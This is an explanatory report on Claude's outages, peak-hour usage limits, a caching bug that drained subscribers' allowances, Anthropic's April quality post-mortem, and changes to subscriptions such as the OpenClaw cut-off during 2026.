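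The comparison is unfair to Claude because the period before mid-July 2025 lowers its median. Claude drew almost no reports in that period, which covers about 195 of the 471 days. The median is the 236th day when all are ranked from fewest reports to most. If the near-zero days fill the first 195 places, the median is only the 41st quietest of the 276 days since mid-July. Claude therefore had to exceed ten times the level of a very quiet day, whereas ChatGPT, which was already popular at the start of 2025, had to exceed ten times the level of an ordinary one.

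User growth also raises the number of reports. A service that triples its users and fails just as often will draw about three times as many complaints. Claude averaged 2,830 reports a day in March, roughly three times February's level, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. Some of that increase must have come from new users, but Ookla's data can't separate their reports from those caused by new faults.

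Raw report totals understate Claude's outages relative to ChatGPT's because ChatGPT has far more users. Both services failed on 3 September, Claude for almost three hours in its longer incident and ChatGPT for two. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives peaks of more than 35,000 US reports for ChatGPT and about 1,400 for Claude. Reports can also fall before service returns. During the outage of 15 April, which drew over 5,100 reports at its peak, TechRadar saw Downdetector's count drop while claude.ai was still down.

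The study is better evidence that Claude's service deteriorated than that it was 20 times worse than ChatGPT's. Reports tripled in one month, in the same weeks that Anthropic itself logged many incidents.

### The causes Anthropic has given

In most entries on the status page, Anthropic reports that it is investigating errors, then that it has identified the cause, then that it has put in a fix. It seldom says there what the cause was. The causes it has explained are quite varied.

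The fullest explanation from the spring concerns the errors on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on 26 and 27 March. An engineer on Anthropic's reliability team, who gave the name Alex, posted it in the online discussion *Claude loses its >99% uptime in Q1 2026* (timpera, 2026). A network inside Anthropic's cloud infrastructure had slowed down, disrupting communication between parts of the system that runs the models. Engineers moved the affected work to healthy machines and restored normal service by 9:30 am Pacific time on 27 March. The text in *Incident History* reads "our infrastructure", without the word "cloud", so it is unclear whether the network belonged to a supplier.

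Outside suppliers have caused some failures. In *Claude.ai, Claude Code, API, and console are experiencing degraded service*, Anthropic traced two and a half hours of disruption in October 2025 to an error at an upstream provider. The error exposed a fault in Anthropic's own systems, which made the outage worse and slowed the recovery. On 28 August 2026, Anthropic also attributed problems with Cowork and the web version of Claude Code to an upstream cloud provider.

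Other incidents were software faults that more chips would not have prevented. The desktop app needed a new version on 25 February, and its Dispatch feature needed one on 29 March. On 31 March, connectors, which link Claude to outside services, disappeared from some desktop apps because they had dropped off organisations' lists of approved connectors.

The causes of the failures on 13 and 28 April are less certain. Anthropic reported that people couldn't log in or that the system couldn't authenticate their requests, but this doesn't show why the login system failed. A faulty change or too many users could cause such a failure.

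Anthropic described the many remaining incidents only as errors on a particular model. It did not blame a lack of chips for any of them, but some probably had that cause. If requests to Opus exceed what the chips assigned to it can handle, some will time out or return errors, and the log entry will look the same as one for a software fault. Anthropic acknowledged the general link between heavy use and poor reliability when it announced its agreement with Amazon.

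### How growth can cause outages

In the same discussion, a user asked Alex whether a general trend was behind the outages, and whether Anthropic often ran out of capacity or kept some in reserve. Alex named "the unprecedented growth that we've seen" as the trend but did not answer the question about reserves. Alex wrote that a company would normally have time to redesign its systems before the extra traffic arrived, but Anthropic sometimes had to do this while the systems were in use.

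Before a question reaches a model, Anthropic's systems have to check who sent it, look up the subscriber's remaining allowance, load the conversation and choose a machine to answer. Ookla's report groups login, routing, rate limits and request scheduling into one layer, separate from the underlying cloud computers. These steps mostly run on ordinary servers and databases. Any of them can hold up the whole service while AI chips sit unused, which is a different problem from a chip shortage.

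Such systems tend to fail suddenly. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, a request takes 1/(μ − λ) seconds on average, where μ is the number of requests a server can handle per second and λ is the number arriving per second. If a login server can handle 1,000 requests a second, each request takes an average of 2 milliseconds when 500 arrive per second, 10 milliseconds at 900 and 100 milliseconds at 990. The 10 per cent rise from 900 to 990 therefore makes requests take ten times as long. Beyond 1,000 a second, the queue grows without limit.

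Retries make this worse. Software often resends a request that returns an error, and an agent will do so without anyone noticing. If a short fault makes every request fail and each program tries three more times, the traffic quadruples. The extra load may then keep the service down after the original fault is over. This may be why services sometimes relapse after a fix, as claude.ai did on 15 April, though Anthropic hasn't published a cause for that relapse.

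A provider can also run short of capacity for one model while it has spare capacity for another, because each model is loaded onto a particular set of machines and moving machines between models takes time. The logs are consistent with this. On 10 April every model except Opus 4.6 had errors. After a failure on 5 June, Opus 4.6 recovered within 17 minutes, but Opus 4.5 took more than two hours.

If heavy use causes outages, they should begin more often at busy times. The weekday peak, from 5 to 11 am Pacific time, covers 30 of the week's 168 hours, or 18 per cent. Pingoru's *Claude API Outage History* (2026) lists 25 incidents between 26 July and 1 October. Twelve of them began in peak hours, compared with the four or five expected if incidents were spread evenly across the week. In the last week of March, however, only one of the ten incidents in *Incident History* began in peak hours.

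The later figures suggest that load plays a part, but there are other possible explanations. Engineers change software mostly during working hours, and those changes can cause faults. Faults are also easier to spot when more people are using the service. Even a strong link with busy hours wouldn't show whether the chips or the login servers had reached their limit.

### Customers who left

The Wall Street Journal reported that Retool, which makes software for building companies' internal tools, was among the business customers that switched away from Claude because of the outages. When Claude fails, such a company's own product fails too, and its customers may not know or care that Anthropic is at fault.

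The Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, considered the API's reliability substandard for business use and warned that poor reliability could slow the adoption of AI in critical work. Hobbyists and programmers can tolerate 20 lost hours in a quarter more easily than a company that has built Claude into its customer service.

Customers could leave Anthropic's own service and still use Claude, since Google and Amazon sell access to the same models. In the discussion that Alex joined, one user recommended Google's version as more reliable, although it charges by the token and doesn't accept Claude subscriptions. Another user had tried it and said that Google's default allowance for Opus was zero and that requests for more were automatically refused. A third user disputed this. These are anecdotes, but if the refusals were common, customers could not always switch to another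 seller.

The departures did little visible harm to Anthropic, whose revenue kept growing rapidly. Nobody has published a count of the customers it lost.

### Reliability from May to December

Claude continued to have frequent incidents after April. Pingoru counted 41 in May, 48 in June and 54 in July, the highest monthly total since it began tracking Anthropic in April. The number then fell to 26 in August and 13 in September.

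Anthropic's uptime figures improved sooner than the number of incidents, which means that each incident cost less time.

| 90 days to | claude.ai | API | Claude Code | Hours lost on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | 98.73% | 98.94% | 99.11% | 27.4 |
| 10 June | 98.82% | 99.17% | 99.02% | 25.5 |
| 26 August | 99.36% | 99.46% | 99.38% | 13.8 |
| 4 September | 99.4% | 99.5% | 99.44% | 13.0 |

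The time lost on claude.ai halved between April and September. ChatGPT was still more reliable in early September, with 99.64 per cent uptime, or just under eight hours lost in 90 days. The gap was much wider for developers. OpenAI's API had 99.94 per cent uptime, or 1.3 hours lost, against 10.8 hours for Anthropic's.

Serious failures continued through the summer and autumn. On 24 August, requests to several models failed more often than usual for nearly three hours, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), and two brief login failures followed later that day. On 29 September, all the main products had errors for an hour. After reducing the error rate, Anthropic found that a second problem was stopping many people from signing in, and asked those still signed in not to sign out. It also warned that some messages sent during that hour might not have been saved.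 The status page also failed for a time on 14 August because of an invalid security certificate.

*Anthropic* (2026), from outages.live, counted 46 incidents in the 90 days to 23 November. They fell on 42 days and had a median length of 1 hour 14 minutes. April alone had 49 incidents, so they had become about a third as frequent, though Claude users could still expect one nearly every other day.

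The autumn looks worse in Pingoru's count of hours, which shows an incident open for 16 per cent of September and 28 per cent of the first three and a half weeks of October, compared with 6 per cent of April. With only 13 incidents in each of those periods, a few that stayed open for days must account for most of the time. An incident can stay open while nearly everything works, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often Claude was unavailable.

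The latest incidents were small. On 27 November, requests to Claude Fable 5.2, then Anthropic's strongest public model, returned errors for 16 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 27 November 2026* (2026). On 2 December, some customers who had just bought more usage stayed locked out because their credits arrived late. The fault was in billing, not the models, and lasted 1 hour 14 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 2 December 2026* (2026).

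## Peak-hour limits on Claude and the faults that used up allowances

Besides the outages, Claude's subscribers complained in the spring of 2026 that their allowances ran out too soon. Anthropic caused part of this deliberately, announcing on 26 March that sessions would run down faster during the busiest hours of the working day. A fault in Claude Code caused another part, and Anthropic took about two weeks to fix it and almost two more to explain it. Subscribers could not easily tell the two causes apart, because both made the usage bar in their settings fill faster.

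### How the two limits work together

A session begins with a subscriber's first message, and the session allowance refills in full five hours later. The weekly allowance refills at a fixed time that Anthropic assigns to each account. Work in the chat app, the desktop app and Claude Code counts towards both limits. A subscriber who reaches either limit can wait, move to a larger plan or buy extra usage.

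Anthropic tells its government customers that the session limit curbs short bursts of use, while the weekly limit caps the total over seven days. The weekly limit is much newer, having taken effect on 28 August 2025 (Vonk, 2026, *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31*). VentureBeat reported at the time that Anthropic introduced it because some people ran Claude around the clock in the background and others shared their accounts or resold access. Anthropic expected it to affect 5 per cent of users.

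Suppose a hypothetical plan allows 100 units of use per session and 1,000 per week. A week has room for 33 full sessions, so the session limit alone would permit 3,300 units. The weekly limit stops the subscriber after ten full sessions, or two each working day. A subscriber who uses 60 units a day reaches neither limit. One who needs 150 units on a Monday morning has to stop at 100, even though 900 units of the weekly allowance remain.

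The numbers are invented because Anthropic does not publish the real ones. It says only that usage depends on conversation length, the model, the features and the effort level, meaning how much the model reasons before it answers. Subscribers see their usage as a percentage of their allowance. The Register's *Anthropic tweaks timed usage limits to discourage Claude demand during peak hours* contrasted this with the API, which has a published price for every kind of token, and noted that subscribers have no way to plan their token use.

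When the usage bar fills faster than usual, a subscriber can't tell whether the allowance has shrunk, the task has grown or the software has a fault. Similar arguments had broken out in the autumn of 2025. *Timeline of Claude Session Limits*, by pforret, records that Pro subscribers who had expected 40 to 80 hours of use a week reported getting six to eight, and that users filed more than 30 bug reports about it.

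### The March offer and the peak-hour rule

Anthropic first tried to move demand out of peak hours by rewarding use at other times. From 13 to 28 March, users on the Free, Pro, Max and Team plans could use twice as much per session outside the weekday peak, which ran from 5 to 11 am Pacific time (8 am to 2 pm in New York and noon to 6 pm in London). The extra use did not count towards the weekly limit, so people who used Claude outside the peak could get more from their plan in total. Anthropic promised that limits would afterwards return to their standard levels "at all hours".

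That promise stopped holding for peak hours before the offer ended. On 26 March Thariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, announced on X that the company was adjusting session limits at peak hours "to manage growing demand for Claude". The change covered the Free, Pro and Max plans. Weekly limits stayed the same, and according to The Register, Anthropic allowed more use at quieter times to compensate. Shihipar advised people with heavy background jobs to run them off-peak.

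Shihipar estimated that about 7 per cent of users would now reach session limits they would not have reached before, with Pro subscribers the most likely to do so. PiunikaWeb reported that the figure was about 2 per cent for Max 20x, then the largest individual plan at $200 a month. Anthropic did not publish how much faster a session's allowance ran down at peak hours, and it had never published the size of that allowance.

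Similarweb, which measures web and app traffic, estimated that the Claude app had 20 million monthly users at the end of February, according to Nolan. If Shihipar's figure of seven per cent applied to all of them, the rule would have stopped about 1.4 million people who had not reached the limit before. The figure leaves out the heaviest users, who already reached the limit and now reached it sooner. They probably had the most to complain about.

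The end of the offer made the change feel larger than it was. From 29 March, subscribers who worked in the evening had about half the session allowance of the previous two weeks, and those who worked in the morning had less than the old standard allowance. The usage bar didn't show which change was responsible.

On the day PiunikaWeb reported the new rule, OpenAI reset the usage limits on Codex, its coding agent, for every plan so that people could try some new plugins. The reset is weak evidence that OpenAI had spare chips, since a company may give away capacity to win customers from a struggling competitor.

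### What a subscriber gains by moving a job

Suppose the invented plan, with 100 units per session and 1,000 per week, counts each unit used at peak as 1.5 units towards the session limit. A subscriber wants to run a job that needs 80 units.

If the job starts at 8 am Pacific time, it counts as 120 units. The session allowance runs out after 67 units of real work, about five-sixths of the job, and the subscriber has to wait until 1 pm to finish. If the same job starts in a fresh session at 11 am, it counts as 80 units, 40 fewer, so it finishes and leaves 20 units for other work.

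The job uses 80 units of the weekly allowance whether or not it runs at peak hours. This assumes that the higher rate applies only to the session meter, which is consistent with Anthropic's assurance that weekly limits had not changed. A subscriber who runs such a job every working day uses 400 of the week's 1,000 units.

Anthropic gains from the move because it has to own or rent enough chips for its busiest hour, and chip time that goes unused at midnight can't be stored for the next morning. Suppose a service needs 100 chips during six peak hours and 50 during the other 18. It must have 100 chips but uses only 62.5 per cent of their time over the day. If subscribers move 15 per cent of the peak work and spread it evenly over the quiet hours, the service needs 85 chips at peak and 55 the rest of the time, so it can do the same work with 15 fewer chips.

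In practice the saving is smaller, because a company like Anthropic can use idle chips for research at night. But moving even a little work off-peak also makes failures less likely, because waiting times in a nearly full system grow much faster than the load.

The rule's design points to a shortage of capacity at peak hours. Anthropic discouraged use only in the 30 hours of the week when demand was highest, and didn't change the weekly limit, which sets the total a subscriber can use. If its main worry had been that $20 a month bought too much use, lowering the weekly limit would have been the natural remedy. The rule may also have cut total use, because some people who ran out in the morning won't have come back in the afternoon.

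### Allowances that vanished within minutes

Much more serious complaints began several days before the announcement. According to *Claude Code Users Report Usage Limits Draining Up to 5x Faster*, around 22 or 23 March subscribers on the Pro and both Max plans began using up sessions in one or two hours that used to last the full five. Single prompts took 20 to 50 per cent of a session, and one Max 20x subscriber's usage went from 21 to 100 per cent after one prompt. PiunikaWeb described usage bars that jumped from 52 to 91 per cent within minutes.

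A rule that newly stopped 2 per cent of Max 20x subscribers could hardly, by itself, have made one prompt use up 79 per cent of a session. Either the prompt set off an enormous amount of work or there was a fault. Less than a month earlier, Anthropic had reset Claude Code's limits after a bug in its prompt caching drained them too fast, according to MacRumors' *Claude Code Users Report Rapid Rate Limit Drain, Suspect Bug* (2026).

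On 30 March, Lydia Hallie, a product lead at Anthropic, wrote on X that people were hitting limits in Claude Code "way faster than expected" and that the company was investigating. *Claude Code Usage Explosion* (gu-log, 2026) reproduces her post.

In early April, Hallie explained that the two main causes of the usage drain were the tighter peak-hour limits and very long conversations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude Code's usage drain comes down to peak-hour caps*. Claude could by then take in up to a million tokens at once, and people were filling that space. Anthropic had fixed some bugs, but Hallie wrote that none of them had caused users to be charged for tokens they did not use.

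Hallie also passed on advice to use Sonnet 4.6 instead of Opus, which used up limits about twice as fast, to turn off extended thinking when it wasn't needed, and to start fresh sessions. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that the thread drew 1.3 million views within hours and that the tips in particular angered people. Subscribers who had paid up to $200 a month for the strongest model did not want to be told to use a weaker one.

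The explanation turned out to be incomplete. Claude Code still had a serious caching bug when Hallie wrote, and the bug remained active until 10 April.

### How a cache miss uses up an allowance

Prompt caching saves the provider from reprocessing the whole conversation at each step an agent takes. Cached text also counts less against a subscriber's limits, according to Anthropic's *Usage limit best practices*.

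The cache works only if the new request begins with the same text as the stored one. If something near the beginning changes, the provider must reprocess everything from that point on. The stored text also expires when nobody has used it for a while. Either case is a cache miss, and the reprocessed text counts in full.

Suppose cached text counts at a tenth of the normal rate, and an agent is working in a conversation of 200,000 tokens, with each step adding 2,000 more.

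- With the cache, a step counts as 200,000 × 0.1 + 2,000 = 22,000 tokens.
- Without it, a step counts as 200,000 + 2,000 = 202,000 tokens.

The second figure is about nine times the first. If every step misses the cache, a session that should last five hours is over in 33 minutes, even though the subscriber neither asked for nor received any extra work.

Long conversations can use up an allowance quickly even when the software works properly. Someone who returns from lunch to a million-token conversation and types one short question may use as much of the allowance as ten similar steps would have used before the break. Shihipar said in March that this was a likely cause of the extreme cases, especially for people who resumed long conversations. It could explain at least some of the usage bars that jumped after a single prompt, without any bug.

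This also helps reconcile Hallie's statement with what Anthropic found later. The meter may have counted correctly, since the chips did process all those tokens, but Claude Code was sending requests that made the processing necessary. Whether the fault was in the meter or in Claude Code makes little difference to a subscriber.

### The engineering report of 23 April

Users complained about quality as well as limits. They found that Claude Code had become forgetful, repetitive and careless, but the symptoms they described varied with when they used it and for what, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). On 23 April Anthropic attributed the decline to three unrelated changes, which had also affected Claude Cowork and the Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents.

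| In force | Change | Effect on quality | Effect on token use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Lower default reasoning effort | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | Fewer tokens |
| 26 March to 10 April | Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning, through a bug | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool | More tokens counted in full |
| 16 to 20 April | Instruction to keep replies short | Scores 3 per cent lower on one test | Fewer tokens |

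The first change was deliberate. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, it set the default effort to high, but some users found that the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, and it made subscribers' allowances last longer. Anthropic made medium the default on 4 March and explained why in a message in the program.

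Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, so on 7 April it restored high effort as the default. Opus 4.7, released nine days later, has an even higher default.

The second change was supposed to save subscribers some of their allowance. When a session had been idle for more than an hour, its cached text had expired, so the next request would count in full anyway. Anthropic therefore decided to delete the model's older reasoning at that point, to leave less text to process. Claude Code was meant to do this once and then continue as normal.

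Instead, once a session had been idle for an hour, every later request told the API to discard all but the latest block of reasoning. Claude kept a record of its actions but progressively lost the reasoning behind them, which accounts for the forgetfulness. The deletions also changed the text that the cache relied on, so the requests missed the cache. Anthropic believes these misses caused the separate reports of limits draining too fast. It did not publish how many sessions the bug affected or how much of each conversation missed the cache, so the ninefold figure above is closer to a worst case than to a typical one.

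The bug had got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it from Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause. When it later gave Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 the faulty code along with the surrounding code, only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

The third change came with the release of Opus 4.7 on 16 April. The model tends to write at length, which helps on hard problems but uses more tokens. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request, limiting Claude to 25 words between uses of a tool and 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more. Anthropic had seen no harm in several weeks of internal testing, but it then ran wider tests and found the 3 per cent drop on both Opus 4.6 and 4.7. It removed the line on 20 April.

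Only the second change, the caching bug, could have made allowances run out faster while it was in effect. The other two reduced the number of tokens a task used, and reversing them raised token use again. From 7 to 10 April, subscribers had both the restored higher effort setting and the caching bug.

The drain began on 22 or 23 March, before the bug arrived on 26 March, so the earliest complaints must have had another cause. Long conversations and expired caches are the most likely causes, though Anthropic may also have begun to apply the peak-hour rule before announcing it. After 26 March all of these causes overlapped, and there is no public data on how much each contributed.

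Anthropic reset every subscriber's limits on 23 April as compensation. The reset helped people most if they had used up their weekly allowance and their limits were not due to refill soon. It did not restore the sessions that people had lost at the end of March. Anthropic also promised to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, test every change to the system prompt more widely and introduce risky changes gradually.

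### Whether Anthropic cut quality to save compute

Many users suspected that Anthropic had quietly made Claude worse because it was short of chips. The outages and peak-hour limits encouraged this suspicion, as did Anthropic's statement to Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, "particularly at peak hours". Two of the three changes also made the model do less work for each request, which saves compute regardless of why Anthropic made them.

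Anthropic replied that it never intentionally degrades its models. This is consistent with its own account, because the model stayed the same while the software around it requested less work from it. Willison (2026), an independent developer, also concluded that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems" but that the models were not to blame. Still, Anthropic chose to accept slightly worse results when it lowered the default effort, and users who get worse code are unlikely to care which part of the product is responsible.

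API customers saw no decline, and Anthropic cited this as evidence that the model and the systems that run it were sound. This is fair evidence against a secretly weakened model, but weaker evidence about Anthropic's motives. API customers pay for every token, so Anthropic would have had no financial reason to economise on them, but it would have had one to reduce use by subscribers, who pay a flat price.

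The order of events counts against the suspicion that Anthropic cut quality to save compute. It restored high effort on 7 April and withdrew the limit on words on 20 April, when it was still rationing peak hours. If it had made those changes to save compute, it would have had reason to keep them until the shortage eased. The most damaging of the three changes also wasted compute, since every cache miss made Anthropic's chips repeat work they had already done.

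It is more plausible that scarcity influenced the choice of default effort without anyone setting out to degrade the product. Anthropic wrote that it chooses the default by weighing output quality against waiting time and the use of limits. If chips had been plentiful, the limits would have been looser and long reasoning would have used less of subscribers' allowances, so there would have been less reason to choose medium effort. No published evidence shows how much scarcity affected the decision.

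According to Nolan, Dave Kennedy, head of the security company TrustedSec, said the firm had measured a 47 per cent fall in the quality of Claude's code, counting defects, security flaws and unfinished tasks. That is far more than Anthropic's 3 per cent, but the two figures measure different things, and Anthropic's covers only the instruction about length.

Nolan also cites tests by the code-security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52 per cent of tasks. The older Opus 4.1 had done so in 51 per cent and Sonnet 4.5 in 50 per cent, while OpenAI's models did so in around 30 per cent. The tests support the claim that Claude wrote less secure code than OpenAI's models, but hardly show that it got worse in the spring.

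By Anthropic's dates, none of the three changes was in force between the fix of 10 April and the release of Opus 4.7 on 16 April. One user also complained on about 24 April that Claude Code had been "barely usable" for the past couple of days, after Anthropic had undone all three. There may have been other faults, or people who had learned to distrust the tool may have blamed it for ordinary mistakes. Anthropic began investigating the reports in early March and at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in feedback.

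The slow response did at least as much damage as the faults. Anthropic's executives first defended the changes as improvements to speed and token use, and the company gave a full account only seven weeks after the first change. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argued that the silence had encouraged speculation and that developers need to hear about a problem while it is happening. It also accused Anthropic of degrading Claude Code "silently". That is unfair as a description of the first change but true of the second, because Anthropic did not know about the bug.

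### The end of the peak-hour rule

The rule lasted about six weeks. On 6 May, Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced the end of the peak-hour reduction in Claude Code for Pro and Max subscribers. It also doubled Claude Code's session limits on those plans, on Team and on some Enterprise plans. Anthropic credited the new computing capacity it was renting. Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on stage that day that the deal was meant to raise limits for Pro and Max subscribers. Anthropic dropped the rule as soon as it had found more chips, which is the clearest sign that a lack of them had caused it.

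The announcement did not cover the Free plan or ordinary chat. Anthropic's current rules contain no peak-hour reduction for any plan, so the reduction must have ended for those too, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced when.

Doubling the session limit did not increase what a subscriber could do in a week. On the invented plan, a session now allowed 200 units and a week still allowed 1,000, so five full sessions used up the weekly allowance instead of ten. Subscribers who worked in long bursts could finish more in one sitting but reached the weekly limit sooner.

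Anthropic dealt with that a week later by temporarily raising the weekly limit in Claude Code by 50 per cent from 13 May (*Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026). Limits on chat and Cowork did not change. The company extended the offer several times. Vonk noted that when Anthropic extended it on 18 August, the company said it hoped to make the increase permanent but warned that capacity might be tight over the coming weeks.

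Since 14 September the weekly limit in Claude Code has been 25 per cent above the old standard, which keeps only half of the summer's increase. Saini (2026), in *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*, reported the change as a rise, which it was compared with the spring. Compared with the summer's allowance it was a cut of 17 per cent (from 150 to 125 per cent of the old standard), as Anthropic itself pointed out. Reece (2026), a software developer, had to read the notice several times before concluding that it was "actually bad news".

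| From | Session limit | Weekly limit |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Doubled off-peak until 28 March | Unchanged, and the extra use did not count |
| 26 March | Runs down faster at peak | Unchanged |
| 6 May | Doubled in Claude Code, where the peak rule ends for Pro and Max | Unchanged |
| 13 May | Unchanged | 50 per cent higher in Claude Code |
| 14 September | Unchanged | 25 per cent above the old standard in Claude Code |
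| 30 October | Dropped for verified accounts on the largest plan | Unchanged |

### The limits in late 2026

On 30 October Anthropic renamed the two Max plans and removed the session limit from the larger one, now called Ultra, for verified accounts. The prices stayed at $100 and $200 a month (EconoTimes, 2026, *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers*). Most existing subscribers qualified at once, while newer accounts keep a temporary cap until Anthropic has checked them for fraud and abuse. The check is automatic and uses account and payment records (林, 2026, *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制*).

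Anthropic still states the size of its larger plans only as multiples of Pro. Max allows five times Pro's use per session and per week, according to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?*. Ultra allows ten times Pro's weekly use, according to 林. Subscribers paid ten times the price of Pro for that allowance. It did not change when the plan was renamed, so the "20x" in the old name can't have described weekly use.

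Both larger plans also have a separate weekly limit on Fable, Anthropic's most powerful public model line. Pro, at $20 a month, has a session limit and a weekly limit with no published size. Anthropic reserves the right to add further caps to manage capacity.

A verified Ultra subscriber can now use the whole week's allowance in one morning, during the hours when Anthropic was discouraging use in March. Anthropic would probably not allow its heaviest individual customers to do this if the weekday peak were still its tightest constraint. It has kept the weekly limits, which restrain the total cost of a flat-rate subscriber at any hour.

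## Changes to Claude's subscriptions

In April 2026, Anthropic began changing which uses of Claude its subscriptions covered, starting with the outside programs that people ran on them. Because it reversed or shelved some of these changes, many reports from that spring describe rules that no longer apply.

| Announced or noticed | Change | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April | Outside agents stop drawing on subscription limits | Partly reversed |
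| April | Enterprise plans move towards billing by use | Stands, though some customers kept limits |
| 21 April | Pro without Claude Code for about 2 per cent of new sign-ups | A test, and Pro still includes Claude Code |
| May | Separate credits for agents, from 15 June | Paused before it began |
| 7 October | Monthly API credits for Max, Ultra and Team | Stands, on top of the usual limits |

### Why a flat price fails for agents

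Under a flat price, light users pay for heavy ones. Suppose 100 people pay $20 a month. Ninety-five of them cost the provider $5 each, and the other five run agents and cost $200 each. The provider takes in $2,000 and spends $1,475. If five of the light users start running agents too, its costs rise to $2,450 while its revenue stays at $2,000, and the plan loses money.

Google's office software could absorb such a shift, but AI companies' costs rise almost in step with use, a contrast Heim drew in Scientific American. Flat prices also tend to attract people who expect to use many tokens, since they gain the most, while those who expect to use few may do better paying by the token.

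For Claude, list prices give a first idea of the gap. In the spring, AI Price Tracker listed Opus at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The coding tasks in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* took about 24,000 tokens of new input, 329,000 tokens from the cache and 5,700 tokens of output. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal input price, one such task on Opus costs

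24,000 × $5/million + 329,000 × $0.50/million + 5,700 × $25/million ≈ $0.43.

If every step misses the cache, the same task costs $1.91.

| Use | Tasks a month | Tokens | API price with caching | API price without caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tasks per working day | 44 | 16 million | $19 | $84 |
| 10 tasks per working day | 220 | 79 million | $94 | $420 |
| 1 task every 15 minutes, day and night | 2,880 | 1 billion | $1,230 | $5,490 |

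A Pro subscriber who runs two tasks a day gets usage worth about the price of the plan. Ten tasks a day, an ordinary load for a programmer, is worth almost five times the price of Pro. An agent that runs continuously gets usage worth six times the price of the $200 plan if its caching works and 27 times if it doesn't. Session and weekly limits would stop some of this use, but VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) reported that some subscribers' usage exceeded the price of their plans by hundreds or even thousands of dollars.

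Those are list prices, and Anthropic's own cost per token is lower and unpublished. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* takes the margin in its title from the company's stock-market prospectus. If, for illustration, a token cost Anthropic 15 per cent of its list price, the round-the-clock agent would cost about $184 a month with good caching, slightly less than the $200 plan, and about $824 without it. The programmer with ten tasks a day would cost $14 and leave a profit even on Pro. So a subscriber whose tokens would cost more than the plan at list prices doesn't necessarily lose Anthropic money.

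When chips are scarce, Anthropic may have to turn away a customer who would have paid the API price so that it can serve a subscriber. Serving the subscriber then costs Anthropic that sale, which may be close to the full list price. A plan that is profitable when there are chips to spare can therefore earn less in a shortage than selling the same compute through the API, even if nobody's use has changed.

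### OpenClaw and the cut-off of April

OpenClaw is a free, open-source program that keeps an AI agent running for its user. Users can send the agent instructions through a chat service such as Telegram or Discord, and it can work across other apps for hours without supervision. OpenClaw has no model of its own, so users connect it to one. Many chose Claude and signed in with a Pro or Max subscription.

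The program used so many tokens partly because it could run day and night, and partly because of poor caching. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic designed Claude Code and Cowork to reuse as much processed text as possible, and outside tools often did this badly. Reuse is hard for an agent that is always on, partly because cached text expires. According to OpenClaw's documentation, text cached with an API key lasts five minutes by default and an hour at most, so an agent that wakes every half-hour to check for messages will miss the five-minute cache every time.

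Cherny announced on the evening of Friday 3 April that subscriptions would no longer cover such tools. InfoWorld's *Anthropic cuts OpenClaw access from Claude subscriptions, offers credits to ease transition* (2026) quoted an email in which Anthropic told subscribers that from 4 April outside tools "will draw from extra usage instead of from your subscription". The Decoder (2026) gave the date as 5 April, but even then people had at most two days to rearrange their work.

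OpenClaw users could still use Claude by buying extra usage on top of their plans or using an API key, paying by the token either way. To compensate for the lost access, Anthropic gave each subscriber a one-time credit worth a month's fee. According to Noqta (2026), subscribers had to claim it by 17 April. They could also get up to 30 per cent off extra usage bought in advance, or a full refund.

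The credit was reasonable compensation for one month for light users, but trivial for anyone whose agent ran constantly. The Next Web (2026) reported that some people faced costs up to 50 times higher, or $1,000 a month for someone on a $20 plan. That is plausible for an agent working around the clock but far more than an occasional user would pay.

### The partial reversal

By 21 April, OpenClaw's documentation had changed. According to the Taiwanese technology site KOCPC, it now said Anthropic staff had described such use as "allowed again", provided it went through Claude Code. OpenClaw can use the command "claude -p" to start Claude Code in a mode for automated work and pass it the task. Anthropic's servers then receive requests from Anthropic's own program instead of a rival one.

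Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced this widely, and in May VentureBeat still described the April ban as in force. One user of Hacker News, a forum for programmers, wrote that many people had built automated work around "claude -p" because they trusted assurances from Anthropic staff on Twitter. The user feared that a new option in Claude Code, which required an API key, was a first step towards ending that use.

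In May Anthropic announced that from 15 June automated use would no longer count toward subscribers' ordinary usage limits. This covered outside tools, "claude -p" and programs built with the Agent SDK. Subscribers would instead get a separate monthly credit, worth $20 on Pro, $100 on the smaller Max plan and $200 on the larger one. Anthropic would deduct this use from the credit at API prices, and unused credit would expire at the end of the month.

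At the prices above, $20 buys about 47 coding tasks with good caching or ten without. The $200 credit would run the round-the-clock agent for just under five days. VentureBeat quoted Theo Browne, a developer and YouTuber, warning other developers that their usage through the affected tools would fall to a twenty-fifth of what it had been. If that was right for the $200 plan, the plan had been covering about $5,000 of use at API prices, close to the table's figure for an agent that always misses the cache. Zed, which makes a code editor that can run Claude Code, called the planned change a major cost increase for anyone who used agents heavily.

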